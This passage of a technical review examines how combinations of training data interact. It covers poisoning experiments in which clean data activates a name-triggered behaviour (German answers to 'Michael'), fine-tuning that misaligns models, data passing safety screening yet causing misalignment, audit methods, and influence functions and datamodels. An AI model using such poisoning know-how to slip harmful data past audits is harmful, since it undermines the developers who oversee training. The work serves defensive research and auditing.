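Several other results fit this account. When the researchers removed the names from every prompt, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. Replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data, which makes q roughly zero, also gave 0% German answers. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, while 500 gave 18.0% German answers. This would be expected if too few poisoned examples keep g low regardless of the amount of clean data.

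The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity toward the pattern that an instruction to speak German produces. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. In a model trained on the mixture, it was 600 for Michael and close to zero for other names. The poisoned lists alone had an effect, but it was too small to change any answers.

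According to the regression formula, no number of poisoned examples can make up for missing clean ones, but Gemma reached 26% when trained on 50,000 poisoned lists alone and 100% on 200,000. The regression also doesn't account for how training divides data into batches. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data lowered the rate once the average batch held less than one poisoned list. It also doesn't explain why Gemma never answered in German when the researchers replaced the usual optimizer, AdamW, with plain gradient descent.

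The peak's position is also a problem. The formula puts it at a poisoned share of at least √q/(1 + √q), which is half when the clean data matches exactly. With bird names, the peak came at 15% or less, so q would have to be about 0.03 or below. That seems too low, because the clean and poisoned requests differed only in the user's name, though the answers named different birds. The regression reasonably explains why contrast helps, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much clean data is dangerous.

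The effect was weaker or absent in several settings. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the clean answers lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instruction data and to 6.0% with math word problems. The researchers found no homeopathic learning with a dataset of risky financial advice, which misaligned the model on its own. When they fine-tuned all of Gemma's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs but later stopped in six.

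The experiments show that clean data can activate poisoned data, but not how often this happens in real training sets. All the language models were small, and the researchers constructed most of the mixtures to test the effect. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poisoned data or makes no difference.

### Auditing datasets one at a time

Someone who trains a model on dataset A alone and finds the data harmless has measured v(A) − v(none), but a developer who plans to add A to an existing mixture B needs to know v(AB) − v(B). For the German lists, the first effect is 0 points and the second is 72. Reading the examples one by one would not have revealed the second effect, since they contained only numbers.

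Data can also cause harm without a trigger or a bad source. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on advice that was appropriate in its own context, such as selecting farm animals by sex. The share of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6%–3.4% before training to 29.2%–51.1% afterward. The models' results on broad safety tests changed little.

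The harm again depended on the rest of the mixture. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding general safety data didn't reliably reduce the misalignment, even at four times the amount of the original training data, but adding good answers to privacy questions did. Anyone judging the effect of the farming advice therefore has to state whether the mixture also contains examples about equality between people.

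*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed safety screening but still misaligned a small research model.

Auditing each dataset separately still catches many problems. Insecure code and risky financial advice each misalign models on their own, so an auditor who trains a model on either and tests it will see the misalignment. Reading the data before training also helps. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model read each fine-tuning dataset and rate how strongly it encouraged misbehavior. They combined these ratings with the target model's existing tendencies and with how often each kind of misbehavior had appeared in other training runs. Given one case in which misbehavior rose and one in which it didn't, the method rated the first as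 riskier 80.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The tests used new datasets and models more capable than those used to develop the method. Leading models asked directly for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%.

That success rate is good enough for a first screen but not for declaring a dataset safe. When Chen and colleagues used the ratings to filter a real chat dataset, the models trained on it usually did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations. The forecasts also concern misbehavior on general test questions, so a forecast of good behavior could be correct even for a model that misbehaves when a trigger appears.

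As a second check, an auditor can train a small model on the dataset together with the most similar data from the mixture it will join. The test prompts should include features that are common in the dataset but rare elsewhere, such as a particular system prompt or answer template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features before combining data from different sources, though they haven't tested this.

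### Interactions between pretraining domains

Developers face a larger version of the same problem when they divide a pretraining budget among domains such as code, books and web text. The shares have to sum to 100%, so a domain's effect always depends on what it replaces.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, use a model that statisticians developed for recipes and chemical blends:

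loss = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j

Here x_i is the share of domain i, and the second sum covers every pair of domains. A negative β_ij means the pair gives a lower loss than the separate terms predict. They fitted this model to the results of 512 tiny language models, which another team had trained on random mixtures of 17 domains. Several domains that looked weak on their own became useful when paired with others, especially web text.

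Diminishing returns can produce the same pattern even when the domains don't help each other. Suppose each of two domains lowers the loss by 2x − x², where x is its own share, regardless of the other's share, so their benefits are additive. When the shares are x and 1 − x, the total benefit is 1 + 2x(1 − x), and the fitted model shows an interaction. A negative β_ij is therefore a good reason to mix two domains, but weak evidence that one makes the other more useful.

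*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) looked for interactions by comparing 52 existing open models. Combining code with science or math seemed to have a larger effect than their separate effects predicted, while combining math with books seemed to have a smaller one. But adding terms for these pairwise interactions raised the typical share of variance explained in held-out models only from 90.6% to 91.2%. The models also differed in other ways, so the estimates are associations.

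To check their predictions, Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models on the mixtures they expected to be best and worst for each of three tasks. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. But they chose the mixtures using only the domains' separate effects, so the check doesn't test the effects of pairs of domains. In the larger models, the mixture predicted to be worst for grade-school math beat an equal split.

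Interactions may matter less when the goal is to predict text from a single domain. For that goal, the optimal mixture under the laws fitted in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) usually consists almost entirely of that domain, which makes sense when domains overlap little. Synergy between domains is more plausible on broad benchmarks that draw on several kinds of knowledge.

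In this literature, a scaling law can be called additive even when the domains in a mixture interact. In the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the term means that the mixture changes the lowest achievable loss but not how quickly more data or a larger model reduces the loss. The survey also describes methods that train one model per domain and combine the models' predictions to approximate a mixture, instead of training on the mixture itself. This saves a lot of computation, but it can't reveal behavior that appears only when one model trains on the domains together. For the German lists, it would combine two models that never answer in German, and so predict that a model trained on the mixture wouldn't either.

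## Estimating the influence of groups of examples

Most of the experiments so far required retraining models, which takes time and money. Influence functions avoid this by using one trained model to estimate how an outcome would change if a training example's weight changed slightly. To judge a whole dataset or filter, researchers usually add up the estimates for its examples. Adding separate estimates can't show interactions among the examples, and the total can be ten times too small even when every individual estimate is nearly right. The total is more useful for choosing which groups to test by retraining than for measuring how much a group contributed.

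### From one example to a group

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimize the total loss, which is the sum of the losses on all training examples plus a penalty on large parameters. We can then derive the influence of example i on an outcome f in three steps.

1. Reweight the example by multiplying its loss by 1 − ε. The gradient of the total loss was zero at θ, because θ was the minimum. It is now −ε g_i, where g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i.
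2. Shift the parameters to where the gradient is zero again. The Hessian H, a matrix that describes how the total loss curves, gives the change in the gradient as the parameters move. The shift δ therefore has to satisfy Hδ ≈ ε g_i, so δ ≈ ε H⁻¹g_i.
3. Project the shift on the gradient of the outcome, ∇f. The outcome changes by about ∇f · δ.

Removing the example completely means setting ε to 1, which gives

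change in f ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹g_i.

The outcome has to be a smooth function of the parameters, such as an average loss. The rate of toxic answers on a test isn't smooth, so an investigator has to estimate the influence on a smooth substitute instead, such as the probability the model gives to a fixed set of toxic answers.

For a group S, g_i becomes g_S, the sum of the members' gradients. Since ∇f and H are the same for every group, the group's influence is exactly the sum of its members' influences. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. Removing a group also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the remaining loss holds the parameters in place less firmly. The one-step Newton approximation takes this into account:

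δ ≈ (H − H_S)⁻¹g_S,

where H_S is the group's part of the Hessian. Because H_S differs from group to group, these estimates don't add. They also cost more, because each group needs its own matrix inversion.

Attribution claims usually concern groups of examples. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue that leaving out one example among billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically significant amount, so the effect of a single example may not be well defined.

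### Nine identical points

A model with one parameter, t, shows how large the error can be. The training data are nine identical points with y = 1. Each point has a loss of ½(t − y)², and training minimizes the sum of these losses plus a penalty of ½t². The penalty pulls t below 1, so training ends at t = 0.9.

Each point adds 1 to the curvature, as does the penalty, so H = 10. The gradient of each point's loss is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If the outcome is t itself, the influence estimate for removing one point is −0.1/10 = −0.01. Removing the point actually lowers t from 0.9 to 8/9, a change of about −0.011.

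The estimates for all nine points sum to −0.09. But removing the points leaves only the penalty, so t falls to 0, a change of −0.9. The Newton approximation gives the correct change by dividing the summed gradient, −0.9, by the remaining curvature, 1. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere.

| Points removed | Sum of influences | Newton approximation and true change |
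|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.011 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 8 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| 9 | −0.09 | −0.90 |

The points are redundant, so removing any one of them does little while the other eight remain. The influence function has the same limitation as a leave-one-out ablation, because it measures each point's effect with all the others present. Using it to estimate the group's effect assumes that each point's effect stays the same as more data is removed.

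When groups of examples have synergy, the sum of their separate effects can overestimate the effect of removing them together. In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, the rate of German answers was 72%, and removing either kind of list eliminated them. An additive estimate would predict that removing both kinds lowers the rate by 144 percentage points, twice as far as it could fall.

The direction of the error also depends on whether the developer removes data or adds it. Adding nine more copies of the point raises t by only 0.047, to 18/19, while the influence estimate is 0.09. So the sum underestimates the effect of removing duplicates and overestimates the effect of adding them. This explains why *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) can warn that additive scores over-count near-duplicates, while studies of removal find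 that influence estimates are usually too small.

### Right ranking, wrong size

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well the sum of individual influence estimates predicts the effect of removing a group of examples. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. For each of five datasets, they constructed 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained without each group. Most groups consisted of similar examples, chosen to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, but the estimates were often far from the right size. Most estimates were too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test example.

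The table for the nine points has the same pattern. As the number of removed points rises, the estimate and the true change both grow, so the estimates put the groups in the right order even though the last is wrong by a factor of ten. For k copies of one point, Koh and colleagues prove that the Newton estimate is the influence multiplied by

1 / (1 − kh),

where h is one copy's share of the curvature in the direction that matters. In the example h is 0.1, so the factor is 1.1 for one point and 10 for nine. The factor is large when little other data constrains the model in the same direction.

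The ranking is right when this factor varies less between groups than the influence does, but it can be wrong otherwise. Suppose the model has a second parameter, u, with a penalty of ½u² and 19 points with y = 5, and that the outcome is t + u. Removing nine of those 19 points has an estimated effect of −0.11 and a true effect of −0.20. The estimate therefore ranks this group above the nine points that determine t, even though the true effect of removing those is more than four times as large. The estimate is further off for the points that determine t because no similar points remain after they are removed, whereas ten remain in the other group.

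Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets where the estimate had the wrong sign or the ranking was poor, and concluded that their good results must depend on properties of real data that they couldn't identify. They also left open whether the results would hold for neural networks. On their evidence, a developer with a simple classifier could use influence to choose which of 20 data sources to leave out of a test run, but not to estimate how many points of accuracy that source contributes.

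### Corrections for interactions

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order shift in the parameters, δ_S = H⁻¹g_S, but add a term for the curvature of the outcome:

change in f ≈ ∇f · δ_S + ½ δ_Sᵀ H_f δ_S.

Here H_f is the Hessian of the outcome, not of the training loss. Since δ_S is a sum over the examples in the group, the second term splits into a contribution from each pair of examples. When the outcome is a loss that curves upward, a pair's contribution is positive if the two examples move the model in similar directions and negative if they move it in opposite directions. If a developer adds data instead of removing it, the first term changes sign and the second does not, so similar examples make each other less useful.

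They tested the correction by retraining without groups of very similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. The plain sum ranked groups well in one simple case, but its correlation with the actual effects was near zero in the harder ones, so Koh and colleagues' result did not hold there. The correction improved the ranking in all six cases, raising the correlation by up to 0.67.

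They also used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool, and trained the model on them. The average score was 66.85, compared with 63.00 for random selection and 57.31 for plain influence. On grade-school math, the model scored 46.75% with random data, 19.35% with plain influence, and 52.69% with the corrected version. Ignoring redundancy can therefore make influence worse than random selection for choosing data. Two methods that looked for examples similar to the task did better on math than the corrected version, at about 58%. The experiment shows that the correction helps with selection, but its accuracy at that scale is unknown because no one retrained Llama without particular groups to check the estimated effects.

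The correction fails on the nine points. If the outcome is t itself, it has no curvature, so the added term is zero and the estimate stays at −0.09. If the outcome is the loss ½(t − 1)², the plain estimate is 0.009 and the corrected one is 0.013, while the true change is 0.495. The correction improves the last step of the derivation, from parameters to outcome, but most of the error here comes from the step before, where the estimated shift in t is a tenth of the real one.

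Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, had already tried to correct that earlier step by adding a second-order term to the parameter shift. Their formula also raises the weight of the remaining examples, so it divides by zero when the group is the entire dataset. A plain second-order expansion gives −0.09 − 0.081 = −0.171 for the nine points, still far too small. Each further term would be 0.9 times the previous one, so the expansion would need 22 terms to come within 10% of the true change.

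| Estimate for removing all nine points | Change in t | Change in ½(t − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influences | −0.090 | 0.009 |
| With the pairwise correction | −0.090 | 0.013 |
| With a second-order parameter shift | −0.171 | 0.017 |
| With both corrections | −0.171 | 0.021 |
| One-step Newton | −0.900 | 0.495 |
| Retraining | −0.900 | 0.495 |

In logistic regression on handwritten digit images, Basu and colleagues improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when they removed half the data. In deep networks, neither their method nor the plain sum gave good estimates. Heo and colleagues found that combining this correction with their own made little difference in some cases and lowered the correlation substantially in others. They suggest that a retrained network's parameters may not change smoothly as a group's weight changes, which would make a second-order expansion unreliable.

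An option that takes less computation is to calculate a Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) found that this matched retraining much more closely than the usual sum did, especially when a model had many parameters relative to the number of examples. The experiments covered only logistic regression and removed at most 5% of the data. On the nine points, the method gives exactly the right answer for one point but only −0.1 for all nine. The paper's proof that the method is accurate assumes that different examples affect mostly different directions in the model, and duplicates violate that assumption.

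### Finding relevant data in language models

The derivation's assumptions don't hold for language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient in step 1 doesn't start at zero. The loss can also curve downward in some directions, in which case H⁻¹ doesn't describe how the model would settle after a change. H is also far too large to invert, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Researchers therefore use approximations such as K-FAC, which breaks H into smaller pieces, one or more for each layer.

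In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these approximations find the right training data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained other models without the sentences that contained some target, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. To be sure the removed sentences mattered, they kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. To isolate the target, they scored each training sentence by how much more it supported the correct answer than a wrong one. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target.

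The best method's success rate was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars," about 50% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself." For facts, it was 35% in one set of training data and 26% in another. For reflexives, an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee," for example, could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy."

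Such a list can suggest where a behavior came from, but it gives little information about the effect of removing the whole group. Sindlinger and colleagues chose targets that a model should learn from individual sentences rather than combinations of them, yet they report that interactions between examples still played a considerable role. Facts were especially hard to isolate. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which is consistent with Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that models also learn facts from less direct evidence.

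The choice of method also affects the answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity of meaning between texts, or shared words. Their rankings of the training data agreed moderately within each of these families and very little between them. The rankings therefore can't all be close to the one retraining would give, though the comparison doesn't show which is closest. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. An investigator can guard against this by naming the method before calculating any scores.

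### Following the training run

Another approach doesn't assume that training has converged and instead follows the model through its actual training steps. Leaving example i out of one step changes the parameters by η g_i, where η is the learning rate. Each later step multiplies that difference by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix and H is now the curvature at that step. The estimated effect is the dot product of the final difference and ∇f. This estimate correctly depends on when the model saw the example.

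This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this mismatch was the largest source of error they could correct. They measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining with one example left out of one step.

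| Model | Estimates that assume plain gradient descent | Estimates that account for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

The ranges cover three learning rates for each model, and the lowest correlations came with the highest rates. For Llama, the correlation was 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.28 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. An investigator who borrows a method that worked well at a low learning rate should therefore test it again at the rate used in the run under investigation. Accuracy also fell as the number of training steps after the omission rose, so these methods are least reliable for data the model saw early. Deng and colleagues left out one example at a time, so they didn't test whether adding the estimates for individual examples gives the effect of a group.

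Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated the influence exactly by differentiating the final outcome through every step of training. They fixed the random seed and the order of the data, so the estimates apply to one particular model. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma.

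These are by far the best results for a language model of that size, but "exact" describes the slope, not the effect of removing a group. For the nine identical points, trained to convergence, the exact slope is −0.01 per point, so Ilyas and Engstrom's method would also predict −0.09 for all nine. They found that the method's predictions became less accurate as they removed larger fractions of the data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

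Random removal is also a weak test of additivity, because it rarely removes every copy of a document. A random 1% of a large dataset would include all nine copies of a document about once in 10¹⁸ draws. A developer who filters out a topic or drops a data source removes all the similar documents together, which is when redundancy matters most. So the correlation of 0.97 doesn't justify using summed influences to predict the effect of a filter. Before using them this way, a developer should retrain without a few coherent groups, including at least one that has no close substitutes in the remaining data, and compare the predicted and actual effects by size as well as ranking.

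Calculating exact influence takes three to five times as much computation per outcome as training the model once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for many outcomes by measuring a smaller number of combinations of them and estimating the rest, and tests this on models with up to 92 million parameters. But an investigator with one outcome and one suspicious dataset can measure the dataset's effect directly by retraining once without it. With two datasets, training the four models needed to measure an interaction takes about as much computation as one exact influence calculation, which can't measure the interaction. Influence is the better use of computation when the investigator needs to narrow down hundreds of candidate groups.

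To make a claim about the training recipe, and not just one model, an investigator also has to repeat the calculation with several seeds and average the results. Ilyas and Engstrom note that exact estimates for individual models would make this possible, though each seed requires more computation.

### Several stages, reinforcement learning and timing

An influence estimate for fine-tuning data treats the pretrained model as fixed, so it can't attribute behavior to pretraining. The Gemma result, for example, concerns only the instruction data. Even within one stage, Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to train for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation, because their method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. The method can't account for data the model saw during those steps.

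Interactions between stages are therefore easy to miss. Calculating the influence of SFT examples shows how much they matter given one pretrained model and no later training. Finding out whether a pretraining filter changes their influence would require repeating the calculation on a model pretrained with the filter. If DPO follows SFT, the calculation has to continue through DPO and include DPO's reference model, which also depends on the SFT data. The same mathematics can in principle cover a whole pipeline, but each test described here covered only one stage.

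They also covered only supervised training, in which the examples are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning the model writes the responses it then learns from, so removing a prompt or changing a reward also alters the later training data. A calculation that replays the recorded responses leaves this out. This could be serious where reinforcement learning works only after SFT, because without SFT the model would never have produced the successful responses in the recording. Until someone validates influence estimates against retraining in such a pipeline, an investigator should rely on ablations for claims about reinforcement learning.

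Influence can also change during training, even within one stage. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants and later to tell mammals from birds. At first, training on the dog example helped the network with sparrows, because both are animals. Later it made the network worse on sparrows, because the network was learning how the two differ. The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining without individual examples. Leaving an example out for only a short period had the largest effect when that period coincided with the peak in the example's estimated influence.

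They report similar sudden changes in language models while the models were learning to use structural features of text such as delimiters. An estimate from the final checkpoint can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect the same data had earlier. For data that developers add at a particular stage of training, such as the synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, the investigator should estimate influence at checkpoints from that stage and confirm the result by leaving the data out during that stage only.

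## Fitting datamodels and reading their errors

Influence functions use one trained model to estimate the effects of training data. A datamodel takes a list of the data in a training set and predicts the outcome of training on it. Researchers fit datamodels to the results of many real training runs, so a datamodel can measure interactions if its formula has terms for them. The most common kind is linear and gives each piece of data a fixed effect. Linear datamodels can predict the results of training on random subsets almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that effects add, because they can do so even when some data works only in combination.

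### From random subsets to a regression

Fitting a datamodel takes five steps:

1. Divide the training data into units, such as single examples or whole sources.
2. Draw many random subsets of the units. The inclusion rate, p, is the probability that a subset includes a given unit.
3. Train a model on each subset and record the outcome.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from which units are present.
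5. Test the predictions on new subsets.

With d units, a linear datamodel has the form

predicted outcome = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d,

where x_i is 1 if the subset includes unit i and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient θ_i is the estimated effect of unit i.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced the method in *Datamodels* (2022), using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, and treating each photo as a unit. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the photos, and another 2.85 million at inclusion rates of 10%, 20% and 75%. This was feasible because each classifier took about 17 seconds to train on one GPU. The outcome was the margin on a test photo, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. They fitted a separate datamodel for each of 10,000 test photos, reusing the same classifiers.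 Because each datamodel had 50,000 coefficients, they added a penalty that sets the coefficients of unimportant photos to zero. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 classifiers without the penalty predicted less accurately than those fitted to 10,000 classifiers with it.

On new random halves of the data, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues measured each actual margin by averaging 100 classifiers trained on the same subset, which removed most of the noise between runs. The correlation pools many test photos, so it partly reflects that some photos are easier than others. But the match was also close within the individual photos the researchers plotted.

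In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training photos for each test photo, chosen for their estimated importance or their similarity to that photo, and retrained. The sum of the removed photos' coefficients had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual change in margin. They still didn't expect accurate predictions for every possible subset. Datamodels fitted at other inclusion rates were better at predicting some removals and worse at others.

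### What the coefficients and errors measure

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out what this regression estimates. In the best linear datamodel, θ_i is the average effect of adding unit i to a random background, in which each other unit is present with probability p. With two units, A and B,

θ_A = (1 − p) × (A's effect without B) + p × (A's effect with B).

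When p is 50%, this is the main effect. In the invented sycophancy example, the thumbs reward adds 2 points without the memory change and 17 with it, so the reward's coefficient would be 3.5 at an inclusion rate of 10%, 9.5 at 50% and 15.5 at 90%. Anyone who reports a coefficient should therefore state the inclusion rate, just as geneticists have to state an allele's frequency.

A more general formula follows from a result that Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) derive in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. If three-way and larger interactions are small, then

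θ_i ≈ L_i − (1 − p) Σ_j I_ij.

Here L_i is the effect of unit i when all other units are present, which a leave-one-out ablation measures, and I_ij is the interaction between units i and j. If the interactions are negligible, θ_i doesn't depend on p, and datamodels and influence functions estimate the same quantity. In a simple classification test, the two methods' estimates correlated at 0.96.

Given this formula, investigators can check for interactions by fitting the datamodel at two inclusion rates and comparing the coefficients. If a unit's coefficient changes by more than noise can explain, the unit probably interacts with others. Investigators should keep the number of training steps the same at both rates, since a lower rate also means less data. A coefficient that stays the same is less informative, because a unit's synergies and redundancies can cancel out in the sum.

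Saunshi and colleagues also explain the error that remains after fitting. They write the outcome as a sum with one term for every possible set S of units:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂_S φ_S(x), where φ_S(x) is the product of (x_i − p)/√(p(1 − p)) over the units in S.

This is a Fourier expansion, and its terms are uncorrelated across random subsets. A linear datamodel can match only the constant and the terms for single units, so its average squared error is the sum of f̂_S² over all sets S of two or more units, the total squared weight of the interactions.

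That result assumes unlimited training runs and outcomes averaged over random seeds. With fewer runs, the error also includes noise and imprecise coefficients. If a linear datamodel explains 60% of the variance, the other 40% might come from interactions or from differences between seeds. Investigators can separate the two by choosing some of the subsets and training several models on each with different seeds.

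To explain why linear datamodels fit so well, Saunshi and colleagues use an idea called noise stability. Start with a random training set x. Make a second one, x′, by going through the units and, for each, keeping its status (in or out) with probability ρ and drawing it again otherwise. The stability of the outcome is

h(ρ) = average of f(x)f(x′) ÷ average of f(x)².

An interaction among k units contributes to h(ρ) in proportion to ρᵏ, so large interactions contribute very little when ρ is small. If the outcome is stable anyway, interactions can't make up much of it. The bound is

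(squared weight of interactions) ÷ (squared weight of all terms) ≤ (1 − h(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²).

Saunshi and colleagues expect outcomes to be stable because two large training sets with many examples in common should produce similar models. They measured stability for 1,000 test images, and it exceeded 0.9 for about 44% of them. They also measured stability at several values of ρ to estimate the interactions' share directly, and that share was below 0.1 for almost half the images. The number of models this estimate requires doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, so it takes far fewer runs than fitting a datamodel.

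These figures are less reassuring than they look, because "all terms" includes the constant. If an image has a large average margin, the constant makes up most of the total and the interactions' share is small, even if interactions cause most of the variation around that average. This may partly explain why Saunshi and colleagues found the best linear fits for images that models classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and the worst for images near the boundary between classes. To test whether effects add, it is better to leave out the constant and report the share of variance.

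### Why a good fit does not show additivity

Even the share of variance can mislead. Suppose one source names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace. A model can answer "Where was the company's founder born?" only if it trains on both, so the effect is a pure synergy. The outcome is x₁x₂, and each source is included independently with probability p.

- The outcome occurs with probability p², so its variance is p²(1 − p²).
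- Each source has an effect of 1 when the other is present and 0 when it isn't, so each coefficient is p.
- Each x_i has variance p(1 − p), so the two additive terms together have variance 2 × p² × p(1 − p) = 2p³(1 − p).

Dividing the additive variance by the total gives

additive share = 2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p)(1 + p)] = 2p / (1 + p).

The table shows how well the linear datamodel fits at three inclusion rates, and how large a loss it predicts when a developer removes one or both sources from the full dataset.

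| Inclusion rate | Variance explained | Predicted loss without one source | Predicted loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 67% | 50 points | 100 points |
| 90% | 95% | 90 points | 180 points |
| True loss | | 100 points | 100 points |

The sources interact the same way in every row, and only the sampling differs. At an inclusion rate of 90%, 18% of the subsets lack exactly one source and 1% lack both. A linear datamodel can fit the subsets with one or both sources almost perfectly. Its error is large only on the subsets that lack both, which are too rare to affect the fit much. If the total includes the constant, as in Saunshi and colleagues' measure, the interaction's share at this rate is only 1%.

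Redundancy gives the opposite pattern. If either source alone is enough to produce the outcome, the linear datamodel explains 95% of the variance at an inclusion rate of 10% and only 18% at 90%. The datamodel fitted at 10% predicts that removing one source from the full dataset will lower the outcome by 90 points, but the removal has no effect. A good fit therefore can't rule out synergy when the inclusion rate is high, or redundancy when it is low. An interaction of size I between two units contributes I²p²(1 − p)² to the variance at inclusion rate p. This contribution is largest when p is 50%, which makes 50% the best rate for detecting pairwise interactions.

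A rate of 50% doesn't help if the units are documents and the question is about a whole source. Suppose a source has 1,000 documents about a fact, and a model learns the fact from any 50 of them. Practically every random subset includes about 500, so the model always learns the fact and every document gets a coefficient of zero. The datamodel would make perfect predictions on new random subsets but would wrongly predict that removing the whole source has no effect.

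Saunshi and colleagues describe another case where adding up effects fails badly. A model classifies a test image correctly only if its training set includes more than half of a group of related examples. Suppose the group has 21 examples and the inclusion rate is 90%. One example changes the result only when exactly 10 of the other 20 are present, which happens in about 0.0006% of subsets. The 21 coefficients sum to 0.014 percentage points, but removing the whole group lowers accuracy on the image by 100 points. At an inclusion rate of 50%, the coefficients sum to 370 points, nearly four times the actual drop. For rates above 50%, Saunshi and colleagues prove that the underestimate can grow exponentially with the number of examples removed.

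Effects that don't add in the probability of a correct answer can still add in its log-odds, as they do when the log-odds rise steadily with the number of related examples. Saunshi and colleagues suggest this as one reason that Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels predicted removals well, since those datamodels predict a margin, which behaves much like log-odds. Another likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training photos in each class, so many similar photos remained even after the largest removals. Neither condition necessarily holds when a developer drops the only source on a subject and counts harmful answers. To predict the effect of dropping a source, investigators should make the source one of the datamodel's units and test its predictions on removals like the one they're considering.

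### Datamodels with interaction terms

The simplest nonlinear datamodel adds a term θ_ij x_i x_j for each pair of units. With 24 units, there are 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, so a model that includes every three-way interaction has more coefficients than most investigators have training runs.

Zhang and colleagues avoid listing the interactions by using a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two subsets. Theirs is

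similarity = exp(−γ × number of units on which the subsets differ),

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls. The predicted outcome for a new subset is a weighted sum of its similarities to the subsets with known outcomes. This can capture interactions of any size, but it works best near subsets that researchers have already tested.

Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted and actual rankings of outcomes. For a small transformer that learned modular addition, the rank correlation was 0.30 with the kernel and 0.18 with a linear datamodel. For reinforcement learning, where the units were ten robot-control tasks, it was 0.80 with the kernel and 0.76 with the linear datamodel. The kernel helped in both cases, though a correlation of 0.30 is still poor. To save computation, they estimated the outcomes used for fitting from a linear approximation of the model around its starting weights.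 The approximation was usually within a few percent of the model's real outputs, but it could miss interactions that appear only when training changes the model a lot.

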